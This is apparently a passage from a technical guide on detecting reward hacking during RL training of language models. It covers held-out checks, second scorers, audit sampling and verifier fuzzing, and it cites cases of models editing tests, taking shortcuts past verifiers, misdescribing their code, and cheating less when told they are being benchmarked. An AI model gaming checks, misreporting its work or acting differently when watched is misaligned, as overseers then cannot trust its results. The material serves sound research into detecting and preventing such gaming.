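The mean raw reward reveals the falling run but doesn't distinguish the honest run from the hacked one. Testing on new tasks doesn't either if the agent can also edit their tests. Locked tests, the second scorer and the win rate distinguish the honest run from the other two, and the count of test edits identifies the hacked run. Drift and entropy don't distinguish any of the runs.

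### Raw reward by component

If the reward has several parts, the trainer can log the mean of each part over every rollout, before any filtering. This takes almost no extra compute because the scorer has already calculated the values. The separate means reveal a fall in correctness that a rise in some easier term would hide in the total reward.

The search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell had a reward of this kind. In the chapter on that run, Verma explains that F1 was one of five terms. The agent also earned credit for grounding (using words from the passages it had retrieved) and lost credit for extra searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Because the reward was the sum of these terms, the agent could raise it by avoiding the search penalties, even when its answer was wrong.

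Accuracy fell by about 7 points between steps 500 and 1,000, yet the agent looked well behaved at step 1,000, with a grounding score of about 88 percent and roughly one search per question. Verma's introduction describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The chapter's text also describes the reward as still rising at step 1,302, but its table shows the training score collapsing at that step as answers grew too long. The firm finding is that accuracy had dropped by step 1,000 while the score still looked healthy.

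Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma then fixed the problem by multiplying the other four reward terms by a factor that is zero when F1 is zero and grows as F1 rises, so a completely wrong answer earned nothing for good habits.

The mean raw reward can also move because the mix of prompts has changed. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained a model to turn business problems into code for an optimization solver, and compared four versions of GRPO over 200 updates. One version, Downsample, used fewer rollouts on prompts the model had already solved every time. It ended with the lowest training reward of the four but the highest accuracy.

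### Accuracy on a frozen held-out set

This measurement needs a few hundred prompts that never appear in training. At fixed intervals, the model answers all of them with the same prompt template, decoding settings, length limit and answer-extraction code. The same script also runs on the starting model.

The table gives the results of the four T-Rex runs. The validation set had 354 items, made from 177 problems in two versions each. The training reward, entropy and length are averages over the last ten updates.

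| Version | Training reward | Validation at update 0 | Best validation (update) | Validation at update 200 | Entropy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.783 | 40.11% | 50.00% (150) | 48.02% | 0.044 | 2,729 |
| Downsample | 0.701 | 34.46% | 49.15% (120) | 48.87% | 0.057 | 2,129 |
| Replay | 0.719 | 37.29% | 49.72% (150) | 42.66% | 0.058 | 3,118 |
| Virtual Reward | 0.775 | 33.90% | 47.18% (80) | 44.35% | 0.132 | 6,247 |

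When no answer in a group was correct, Virtual Reward subtracted a constant 0.1 instead of the group mean, so every failure got a negative advantage. Its training reward averaged 0.739 over updates 41 to 100 and rose to 0.775 by the end, while its validation accuracy fell from 47.18 to 44.35 percent.

That fall is only 10 items out of 354, well within noise. The two curves also measure different things, because the model sampled its answers at random in training but always chose the most likely token in validation. The training reward also scored some kinds of failed code lower than others, such as code with syntax errors, so it could rise without any more correct answers. The longer answers and higher entropy make a real problem more likely, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish one. Replay, which inserted a stored correct answer into groups where every answer had failed, got 25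 fewer items right at update 200 than at update 150. The team suspects overfitting to the training prompts.

A change in the test procedure can look like a change in the model. In its main run, the same team switched to a template that asks for written-out reasoning, and the same weights' score fell from 46.61 to 33.05 percent. In 98 of the 354 answers, the model hit the length limit before it finished reasoning. Verma reports a 14-billion-parameter model whose 16.7-point gain under greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token) became a 23.6-point loss with its thinking mode on. Another of Verma's models looked broken when the script cut answers off at 512 tokens and extracted the final answer with a loose pattern. With thinking mode off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and strict extraction, it scored 90.5 percent, against 89.5 for its starting model. The extractor and decoding settings should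 therefore match how people will use the model and stay fixed during the run.

The scorer for the held-out set can also have errors. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) reports four in a scorer written for that study. For one set of programming problems, the scorer defined the function containing the tests but never called it. For another, it stored the tests as text and never ran them. Some scripts counted partial credit above one half as a full pass, and a submitted program could pass by returning an object that compared equal to anything. All four errors could only create false passes. Fetanat discarded three models trained against the faulty scorer. Running some deliberately wrong answers through a scorer before training is an easy way to find such errors.

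Most of the extra compute goes to generating the answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested the model every 10 steps on 100 problems, with two answers each. Ten training steps used 2,560 rollouts, so the 200 test answers added about 8 percent to the number generated.

### A second scorer that training never uses

A team can also watch for a gap between proxy and gold scores during training by grading the same rollouts with another scorer whose grades don't count toward the reward.

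*Better Call Reward* logged a correctness score throughout its legal-reasoning run but did not use it for training. The score was +1 for a right yes-or-no answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Over 476 steps, the training reward, which counted citations, legal jargon and length, climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the correctness score stayed near zero. Accuracy on the 320 held-out problems fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent during the run.

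The score barely moved because it counted a missing answer as no worse than a guess. Before training, the model was right on 50 percent of problems and wrong on 40 percent, for an average score of +0.10. Afterwards, it was right on 7.2 percent and wrong on about 3.7 percent, for an average of +0.03. Most answers had hit the 256-token limit before stating a conclusion. The flat score beside a steeply rising reward was still a warning, but plain accuracy would have been a much clearer one.

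In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. One judge graded each rollout against a checklist, and this grade was the reward. A second judge graded the same rollout without the checklist. When the first grade was much higher than the second, the method gave the rollout less influence on both the group's baseline and the update. Because the second judge's grades affected training, the team used a third judge that had no role in it.

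| Measurement | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist judge (the reward) | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Third judge, never used in training | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Share of checklist credits the third judge rejected | 24.6% | 22.0% |

Someone choosing by reward would have picked the GRPO model, which the third judge rated lower. The table compares the two methods at one checkpoint, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

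Tian and colleagues also prove that you can't tell from one score alone whether it is inflated, and that a second score doesn't help if the same inflation affects both. If wordiness adds 0.2 to each judge's grade, the difference between the grades stays the same. A shift in every reward cancels for the same reason when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Two sizes of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the two scorers should be of different kinds, such as a program that runs the code and a model that reads it.

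Where answers are easy to check, a second scorer may add little. Fetanat ran five scorers, from exact matching to a 72-billion-parameter judge, on the same saved maths answers. The measured gain from training was 28 to 33 percentage points, and the scorers differed by at most 1.1 points on any one model. These figures count a problem as solved if the scorer accepts any of 32 answers.

On code, two judges gave the starting model scores of about 96 and 95 percent, leaving almost no room to measure improvement, and they ranked the trained models differently. Fetanat recommends reporting each scorer's grade for the starting model. A judge that starts at 96 percent could still detect a decline, unless it accepts nearly everything.

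Developers also need to check a judge on answers they didn't use to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it matched human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 code directories. Agreement was 51.9 percent on the full suite of 54 repositories. In the same project, an automated prompt-writing loop learned to phrase every explanation in vocabulary the judge scored highly.

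A second scorer costs one more grading call per rollout. Grading a random tenth of the rollouts is enough to track an average.

### Win rate against frozen reference answers

For writing, research reports and other tasks with no answer key, a judge can compare the model's answers on held-out prompts with a fixed set of answers. The starting model's answers are a convenient choice, because the win rate then begins near 50 percent. The judge should see each pair in both orders, since Tian and colleagues list position among the known biases of model judges, along with favoring long answers and the judge's own writing. An answer that wins in both orders counts as a full win, and one that wins in only one order counts as half a win.

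The win rate against reference answers can show a change in quality that rankings within a group can't. With 500 prompts, each check takes 1,000 judge calls. The win rate can mislead if the model learns what the judge likes, as happened with Elo-Evolve's opponents, or if it beats the references so often that the rate stays near 100 percent. Missing or cut-off answers should count as losses, because leaving them out can make a failing model look better, as it did in the ArenaRL tests. Plotting answer length beside the win rate shows whether the model might be winning just by writing more.

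### Counting behaviours

A short program can measure useful features of the transcripts without judging quality, including answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit, the share that state a final answer, tool calls per rollout, edits to test files, and refusals. The main requirement is storage. Verma saves one line per rollout with the text, the reward components, and the version of the reward code, so that people can investigate new questions about an old run.

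These counts can reveal a failure sooner than a quality score. In the legal run, the share of held-out answers that stated a yes or no fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training, almost exactly the limit. The trained model got 65.7 percent right among the roughly 35 problems it still answered, compared with 55.6 percent before training. Together, these figures suggest that most responses reached the length limit before stating an answer.

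Answers can also get shorter. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a training run took 4.8 hours on average, but 2.7 when one pattern took over and shortened the answers. Length alarms should therefore trigger on both increases and decreases, and an unusually fast run is itself a warning sign.

People can also make these counts before training starts. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies models that learn from a teacher model's scores for their own answers. It sorts the untrained model's answers into ten groups by advantage. In one setting, answers with higher advantages were more often correct. In another, the answers with the highest advantages were almost never correct, and were longer, more repetitive and more often cut off. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

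Counting behaviours misses any that nobody thought to count. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, compares chasing one feature at a time to "whack-a-mole". Counts can also change through honest learning, since a better agent may well write more or search less. Once a behaviour earns reward, its count is no longer independent evidence, so the 88 percent grounding score in Verma's search agent was not reassuring. Even test edits need checking, because many of the early ones in Wu and Tang's runs did not produce a pass.

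### Drift and entropy as supporting signs

Drift is the KL divergence of the current model from the starting model, usually estimated from the log probabilities both models assign to the sampled tokens. Computing it takes one extra pass through the starting model, which many trainers already run. Entropy measures how widely the current model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and computing it takes almost no extra compute.

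A rise or fall in entropy or KL isn't inherently good or bad. The survey notes that KL doesn't distinguish between kinds of departure from the reference model, so learning to solve a problem and learning to cheat on it can produce the same KL. Verma suggests investigating when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL exceeds about 0.5, but advises readers to calibrate these limits on their own runs.

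In the T-Rex results, the Baseline run finished with an entropy of 0.044, well below Verma's floor, but had the best peak accuracy of the four runs. The Virtual Reward run finished above the floor, at 0.132, with lower accuracy and answers more than twice as long. A sudden change in either number is a good reason to check the held-out results early, but not to stop a run.

### Setting alarms

An alarm should compare the run with its own starting point, because scorers and test sets differ in difficulty, but a single measurement of that starting point can be unreliable. The four T-Rex runs began from identical weights, yet scored between 33.90 and 40.11 percent at update 0. The team attributes the spread to tiny numerical differences between parallel computations, which can send a token through a different part of the network. Virtual Reward's final score was 10.5 points above its own first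 measurement but only 4.2 points above Baseline's first measurement. Averaging several tests of the starting model gives a steadier reference.

The alarm also has to allow for sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 items and an accuracy near 50 percent, that is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is about ±4.4 points. The difference between two such measurements on separate items has a standard error of 3.2 points. With only 36 items and the same accuracy, the 95 percent interval for a single measurement is ±16 points. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7 percent on a set of about that size and 55.6 percent on 500 questions.

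Using the same items each time makes the comparison sharper, because only the items whose result changed matter. Suppose that, out of 500 items, 60 go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 6 points, and the standard error of the change is

√(60 + 30 − (60 − 30)²/500) / 500 = 1.9 points

The fall is therefore about 3.2 standard errors. If the two measurements had used different items, the same fall would have been about 1.9.

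Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the alarm sounds when a measurement falls two standard errors below its starting value, about half of healthy runs with 30 independent checks will set it off at least once. At three standard errors, about 4 percent will. Another option is to require two bad results in a row.

The uncertainty in a score is at least as large as its sampling error, and can be larger. Verma has two evaluations of the same checkpoint, both with 500 questions per dataset, that average 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and hasn't established which setting differed between them. It helps to save the starting model's answers and grade them again whenever a metric triggers an alert. If the grades of those saved answers have changed, the scorer has changed.

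A separate alarm can watch the gap between scorers. Write P for the proxy reward and Q for the second score, with 0 marking the start of the run:

change in gap = [P(t) − P(0)] − [Q(t) − Q(0)]

In the three-run table, the value used for the gap alarm is 0.12 for the honest run, −0.09 for the falling run and 0.70 for the hacked run. The alarm therefore catches the hack but not the general decline. Detecting the decline requires a separate alarm on the level of Q or of held-out accuracy.

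If the scores have different scales, someone has to convert one to the other. *Better Call Reward* multiplies the change in the second score by a constant fitted on the first tenth of the run, assuming that the two scores still move together then. If the scores are unrelated from the start, the constant is close to zero and the "regret gap" mostly measures the rise in the proxy, so it would go up in a healthy run as well. Fitting the conversion before training, on answers of known quality, avoids this.

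### When a measurement starts to steer the run

A sceptic can object that no measurement stays independent for long. The survey points out that diagnostics come under optimization pressure once people use them to stop training early or add them to the loss. If a team keeps the best-scoring checkpoint, adjusts the reward until the second scorer agrees, and restarts runs that set off alarms, it is fitting the whole process to those measurements.

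Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints on 500 items each. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 4 points above its true accuracy on average. Using the same items for every checkpoint makes the errors similar, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the inflation by choosing a checkpoint on half of the items, then subtracting its gain on the unseen half from its gain on the half used to choose it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn of the same problem when people tune prompts on a benchmark. They recommend freezing the shortlist of candidates and using separate items for selection and evaluation.

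Reusing a test set to choose checkpoints biases the scores, but they are still useful because picking one of 20 checkpoints optimizes against the test set far less than thousands of gradient updates optimize against a reward. Reuse can even be safe under strict conditions. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) considers a team that picks the top-scoring model on a set of items and then uses the same items to test an update to it. The paper proves that the rate of false upgrades stays at its intended level if the items are independent and the team fixed the possible updates without looking at the items. Intuitively, the winner's score probably includes some luck, which makes it harder to beat. A team that revises its reward each time it sees the results doesn't meet those conditions.

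A team can keep a sealed set of held-out items that nobody uses for alarms, checkpoint selection or reward design. Someone outside the tuning work can hold it, and the team decides before the run when to open it, for example once at the end. The T-Rex team did much of this in its main run. It chose a checkpoint using the validation items, then tested it on 131 problems it had kept out of training and development. Accuracy was 50.9 percent, compared with 38.3 percent for the starting model.

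Once a team changes the run because of a result on sealed items, those items are no longer sealed, and the team needs new ones for the next decision. The sealed set also needs a scorer that the model can't exploit. In the three-run example, the hacked run would score 79 percent on new tasks with editable tests, even if the team had kept those tasks carefully sealed.

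## Auditing samples for hacks the reward accepts

To find which passes in training were hacks, someone has to judge the rewarded rollouts again by a stricter standard, because held-out tests only show whether the model can do the task. This usually takes far more work per rollout than running the verifier, so people audit a sample.

### Who or what can audit

A program can audit samples well if the task allows a stricter check than the one that sets the reward. On programming problems, it can run the full test suite where the rollout can't edit it. On the Countdown-Code arithmetic puzzle, it can check that the answer uses the given numbers and reaches the original target. Programs are fast and consistent, but they check only what their authors thought of.

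A person who understands the task can recognize a new kind of hack, but reading 60 transcripts at five minutes each takes five hours. A model judge can read thousands, but it misses some hacks and flags some legitimate work. A practical approach is to have the judge read the whole sample and people read the rollouts it flags, plus some it passes. Without checking some passed rollouts, people can't estimate how many hacks the judge misses.

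### How many rollouts to audit

Suppose a fraction h of rollouts are hacks and the auditor draws n rollouts independently. The chance that none of them is a hack is (1 − h)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one, this has to be at most 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

rounded up. At a hack rate of 5 percent, n is 59. At 1 percent it is 299. For low hack rates, n is roughly 3/h.

If the auditor recognizes only 60 percent of the hacks it reads, h in the formula becomes 0.6h, the rate of visible hacks.

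| Hack rate | Rollouts needed, auditor spots every hack | Rollouts needed, auditor spots 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

A clean sample doesn't show that a run is free of hacks. Even if the auditor is perfect, finding none in 59 rollouts is compatible with a hack rate just under 5 percent. Measuring the rate takes more rollouts than detecting a hack. With 300 rollouts and a true rate of 5 percent, the 95 percent interval is about ±2.5 percentage points.

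Every hack the reward accepts is a passing rollout, so an auditor looking for these hacks can skip the failures. If 25 percent of rollouts pass and 5 percent of all rollouts are hacks that pass, then one pass in five is a hack. The auditor then needs to read only 14 randomly chosen passes, instead of 59 randomly chosen rollouts, to have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one hack.

### One rollout per prompt

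The formula assumes independent draws, but rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, every rollout in 5 percent of the groups is a hack, and no other group contains one. An auditor who reads all eight rollouts in each of eight groups then has only a 34 percent chance of finding a hack, because the 64 transcripts cover just eight prompts. Reading one rollout from each of 64 prompts raises the chance to 96 percent.

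Real clustering is less extreme. At the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured for ordinary verifier errors, those 64 transcripts would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

A batch with 64 prompts therefore supplies a large enough sample to detect a 5 percent hack rate in one step. If the auditor draws one pass per prompt, they should weight each pass by the number of passes in its group when estimating the overall hack rate. Otherwise a prompt with one pass counts as much as a prompt with 16.

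### Spending a limited budget where hacks gain most

An audit can also change training if the trainer lowers the reward of each hack the auditor catches. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li et al., October 2026) studies which rollouts to audit for this purpose and what reward a caught hack should get.

The experiments used two environments. In the first, a 4-billion-parameter model solved LeetCode problems and could define its own test function, which the grader then ran. In the second, a 3-billion-parameter model worked on Countdown-Code. Training ran for 40 steps, starting from checkpoints that already hacked in 24.2 percent of rollouts on LeetCode and 25.4 percent on Countdown-Code. The audit budget at each step was a fixed share of the passing rollouts, 33 percent for LeetCode and 28 percent for Countdown-Code.

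Their method audits whole groups:

1. The trainer counts the passes in each group and sorts the groups from fewest passes to most, leaving out groups with none.
2. It audits every pass in the first group, then every pass in the next, as long as the next group fits in the budget.
3. It audits the first group that doesn't fit with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by that group's passes, so that the average cost matches the budget.
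4. It replaces the reward of each hack it finds with a penalty, then computes the advantages as usual.

The audit order follows from the advantage formula, which reinforces a hack most when few other rollouts in its group pass. Catching such a hack therefore removes the most reinforcement per audit.

The table shows the results for LeetCode, where a pass earns 3.5 and code that compiles but fails earns 0.5.

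| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hack rate in the last ten steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 53.4% | 1 |
| A third, single passes at random | −2.5 | 45.6 to 55.8% | 3 |
| A third, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3 to 51.7% | 3 |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0 to 0.2% | 3 |
| 8 random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% | 1 |
| 8 groups with fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46.4% | 1 |
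| 8 groups with fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4 to 21.1% | 4 |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0% | 3 |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. It also used about half as many audits as the random orders, because the budget shrinks as the hacks disappear. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of its audits found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent when groups were audited in random order. In one run each on Countdown-Code, the hack rate ended at 0.08 percent with this order and 50.1 percent with random order.

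Under random audits, the hack rate understates how common it had become for models to define their own tests. In the last ten steps of the random-order LeetCode runs, 84 to 95 percent of rollouts did so, including nearly all the correct ones. Such a rollout counts as a hack only if its solution fails the real tests. On held-out problems, the models from those runs therefore hacked 32 percent of the time on the hardest third and 2 percent on the easiest third, even though they defined their own tests on over 90 percent of both. An auditor who records attempts as well as successful hacks would see the behaviour on easy problems too.

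### Why the penalty has to go below the failure reward

Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure stops training from reinforcing that hack but does not penalize it. In a group of 16 with 4 hacks and 12 failures, each hack initially has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If the auditor catches all four hacks and the trainer gives them the failures' reward of 0.5, every advantage in the group becomes zero, while hacks in unaudited groups still get positive advantages.

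Li and colleagues instead reflect the pass reward about the failure reward. With a for a pass and b for a failure, a caught hack gets

2b − a

which is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5 in LeetCode. The hacks now lie as far below the failures as they used to lie above them, so their advantages become −1.68 and those of the failures +0.56. The push has the same strength as before, in the opposite direction.

When the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the exact size of the penalty matters little in such a group, because the division rescales it. In one run, a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking. The size does matter if the trainer skips the division.

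The audit budget can still be too small to stop hacking. Auditing 10 percent of passing samples left hack rates of 40 and 45 percent late in training in two runs, while auditing 20 percent brought the rates below 0.3 percent. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10 percent budget kept hacking down for about 15 steps. Hacking then gradually increased, and when the team continued the run, it reached 45 percent within ten steps.

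Much of this is predictable before training. Using about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, the team added up the advantages that hacks would receive after auditing. Hacking should die out if the sum is negative and persist if it is positive. The sign matched the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the team recorded its prediction in advance.

### When random audits need a larger correction

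A standard way to compensate for unaudited rollouts is to apply a larger correction to each hack the auditor catches. If the auditor checks 28 percent of passes, the trainer divides the correction by 0.28, so that the average reward of a hack is the same as if the auditor had checked every pass. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and the intended penalty is −0.8, so the correction grows from −2 to about −7.14 and a caught hack gets −5.94.

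Dividing by the standard deviation defeats this. In a group of eight with four hacks and four failures, suppose the auditor catches one hack. That hack's reward of −5.94 raises the standard deviation so much that its advantage is only −2.42, while the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, more than the failures' +0.17. The late hack rate was 19.1 percent with the division and 0.8 percent without it.

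Even without the division, models trained with this method solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer held-out problems than models trained with the fewest-passes-first method, across three pairs of runs. Fewest-passes-first did about as well as auditing every pass, with 28 percent of the labels. Li and colleagues conclude that the randomness of the correction caused the loss in accuracy, though they haven't identified which part of it.

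They also tried projected audit correction, which had worked for Moya's team on the digit task. The original method collapsed the model within one step in this setting, so they adapted it to the optimizer. Hacking rose to 64.8 percent with the adapted version, but this isn't a clean test of the original.

The evidence for fewest-passes-first is strong for the settings tested, because the team committed to its comparisons in advance and repeated the main ones. But the tests covered only small models in two coding environments, trained for 40 steps, with a strong verifier that took few resources to run and that the team treated as reliable. It is unknown whether hacking returns in longer runs.

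### A separate sample for detection

Auditing groups with the fewest passes first works best for correction, but it can be a poor way to find out how much hacking there is. For example, a batch might have 16 groups of 16 rollouts, with every rollout a hack in four groups, and four correct rollouts and 12 failures in each of the other 12. Hacks then make up a quarter of all rollouts and 64 of the 112 passes. A budget of one third of the passes allows about 37 audits, which all go to the groups with four passes and find no hacks.

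This is the right choice for correction, because penalizing a group made up entirely of hacks doesn't change the update. But those groups contain every hack in the batch. A sample of one rollout from each of the 16 prompts would include four hacks.

Auditing an all-pass group has zero value only if the passes are all hacks or all correct, and nobody knows whether they are before the audit. If eight of the 16 are hacks and eight are correct, catching the hacks changes the advantages from zero to −0.97 for the hacks and +0.97 for the correct answers.

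A team that audits to correct training therefore needs a second sample to measure hacking, drawn at random from all prompts before any filtering. Comparing the two samples also shows whether the first still finds more hacks than random selection would. In the LeetCode runs that gave caught hacks the failure reward, the eight groups with the fewest passes eventually contained no more hacks than eight random groups.

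If the budget is very tight, the detection audit can start with samples from all-pass groups, because a hack the model has fully learned tends to make every sample in a group pass. This estimates the hack rate in all-pass groups, not in the whole run.

### Attacking the verifier before training

Some hacks take less work to find before the model learns them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs, to test verifiers. A script takes tasks with known answers, generates answers that are wrong in particular ways, and runs each through both the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any answer that the verifier under test accepts and the stricter one rejects is a candidate hack.

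Ray tested verifiers with deliberately planted bugs. They accepted 83 percent of the wrong maths answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of these. The rates describe Ray's bugs and test cases, not typical verifiers, but the step-by-step repairs show how much each fix helped. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false passes in maths from 100 of 120 to 28. For code, refusing to count printed text as a correct result cut them from 55 of 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests cut them to zero.

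Ray then ran a simple search that kept whichever answer templates scored well. With the faulty maths verifier, the average reward reached 0.97 while only 15 percent of the answers were correct.

The fuzzer also found that math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted all ten answers that mentioned the right value in passing without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected these and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100 cases, compared with 10 for math-verify. A very strict verifier can reject good answers because of their format. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of the wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it can tell wrong calls from right ones.

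Fuzzing finds only the kinds of mistake that someone wrote into the script. It is still worth doing first because it can run on an ordinary computer without a GPU, as Ray's experiments did.

### The same answer on a renamed task

Another check is to change irrelevant details and see whether the solution still works, as a real one would. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that describe several trains and label each as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks that the rule gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

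The test renames the trains and cars, leaves their colours and other properties alone, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle, so the model doesn't need to answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one is a shortcut.

GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with verifiable rewards, took such shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. Some answers hid the list inside what looked like a rule, and a person skimming transcripts could easily miss them.

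These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a training experiment, in which they trained two copies of a model that differed only in the verifier. With the usual verifier, a gap between the two checks opened partway through training and kept growing, while the gap stayed near zero when the renaming check was the reward.

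All the puzzles came from one benchmark, and the method requires a change that provably leaves the task the same. An auditor might do this for code by renaming variables in the problem or replacing the test inputs, but an equivalent for essays is hard to think of.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A hack may not show in the final answer or the written reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a detection method based on the idea that a hack usually takes less work than solving the problem. TRACE stops the model's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer each time, and records the average reward. A model that uses a shortcut can earn the reward almost at once, however long it goes on writing, while a model that is solving the problem usually needs its full reasoning.

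TRACE scores each rollout by the area under its curve of reward against reasoning length. The threshold for flagging a hack is the model's average score before RL, on the assumption that the model doesn't hack at that stage. The scores use only the proxy reward, so TRACE doesn't need a stronger verifier.

The team planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. One model worked through a counting problem normally, reached 115,200, and submitted −115,200. To label the hacks, the team either replaced the planted answer with a wrong one or regraded the response with the loophole closed, then checked whether the model still got the problem right.

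The evaluation compared TRACE with model judges that read the full reasoning, scoring both by F1, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that were right. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on planted answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths, against about 0.7 for the judge. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the judge below 0.1. Length and KL moved in similar ways in models that hacked and those that didn't.

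TRACE can't score a model that skips its reasoning, as one of the smaller models did after learning to hack. It would also miss a hack that takes a lot of work, such as a long search for a weakness in the grader. A model that has legitimately improved at a problem may be able to answer correctly early in its reasoning, so a high score is a reason to look at a rollout rather than proof of a hack. With five answers at each of ten stopping points, TRACE needs 50 extra answers per rollout, so it suits samples better than whole batches.

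### What Anthropic reports about its own training runs

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a mix of these methods. The company screened RL training episodes for reward hacking and related behaviour. Experts read hundreds of transcripts from various sources, and models reviewed many more. The whole alignment assessment, which included this work, took many person-days.

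The review found that some environments in which the model operates a computer had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and that related hacking carried over to environments held out from training. Anthropic then audited every environment in its computer-use mixture and removed the affected ones from future runs. It reports that Mythos 5.1 cheats successfully in RL environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

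According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had earlier examined several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarize transcripts and then summarize the summaries. By the formula above, 300,000 independent transcripts would almost certainly include a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts. The tools could still miss it, because a summary can leave out the one line that reveals the hack.

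Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports a higher figure from the June card. In coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, about 24 percent of training episodes showed unstated awareness of being graded, and the blog puts the actively exploitative share at 6 percent. The 24 percent is not a hack rate, because a model can be aware of a grader without exploiting it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stronger response, in which the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier so that training wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade it. Most RL has resumed, but some environments remain paused until people review them.

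These are a developer's accounts of its own work, and they describe what it caught. The September card acknowledges that outside evaluators, not the developer's internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

### When the auditor is wrong

If hacks are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest rollouts than hacks. Suppose 1 percent of rollouts are hacks, and a judge catches 60 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of honest rollouts. In 1,000 rollouts it flags about 6 hacks and 20 honest rollouts, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are right. The flagged share, 2.6 percent, is also more than twice the true hack rate.

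People can correct the rate if they know both errors:

hack rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge flags 2.58 percent of all samples, detects 60 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean samples, the estimated hack rate is (0.0258 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1 percent. To estimate the detection rate, a team can mix known hacks into the samples the judge reviews and count how many it flags. If it flags 30 of 50, the estimate is 60 percent, give or take 14 percentage points. This estimate applies only to hacks like the planted ones.

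A model used as a judge may also favour transcripts from related models. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, based on 13 Anthropic model cards, describes a recurring pattern in which Anthropic's best current model monitors the next model's training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, so a judge shouldn't be told where a transcript came from.

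People also make mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming rollouts that automatic graders had marked as cheating and suspecting that the graders were faulty, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the graders were right. The model had described its solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code. An auditor should check the code, files and tool calls before reading the model's account of them.

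The same post, which its author calls very tentative, gives a reason to audit real training rollouts instead of special test prompts. Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one environment fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

### Training against the auditor

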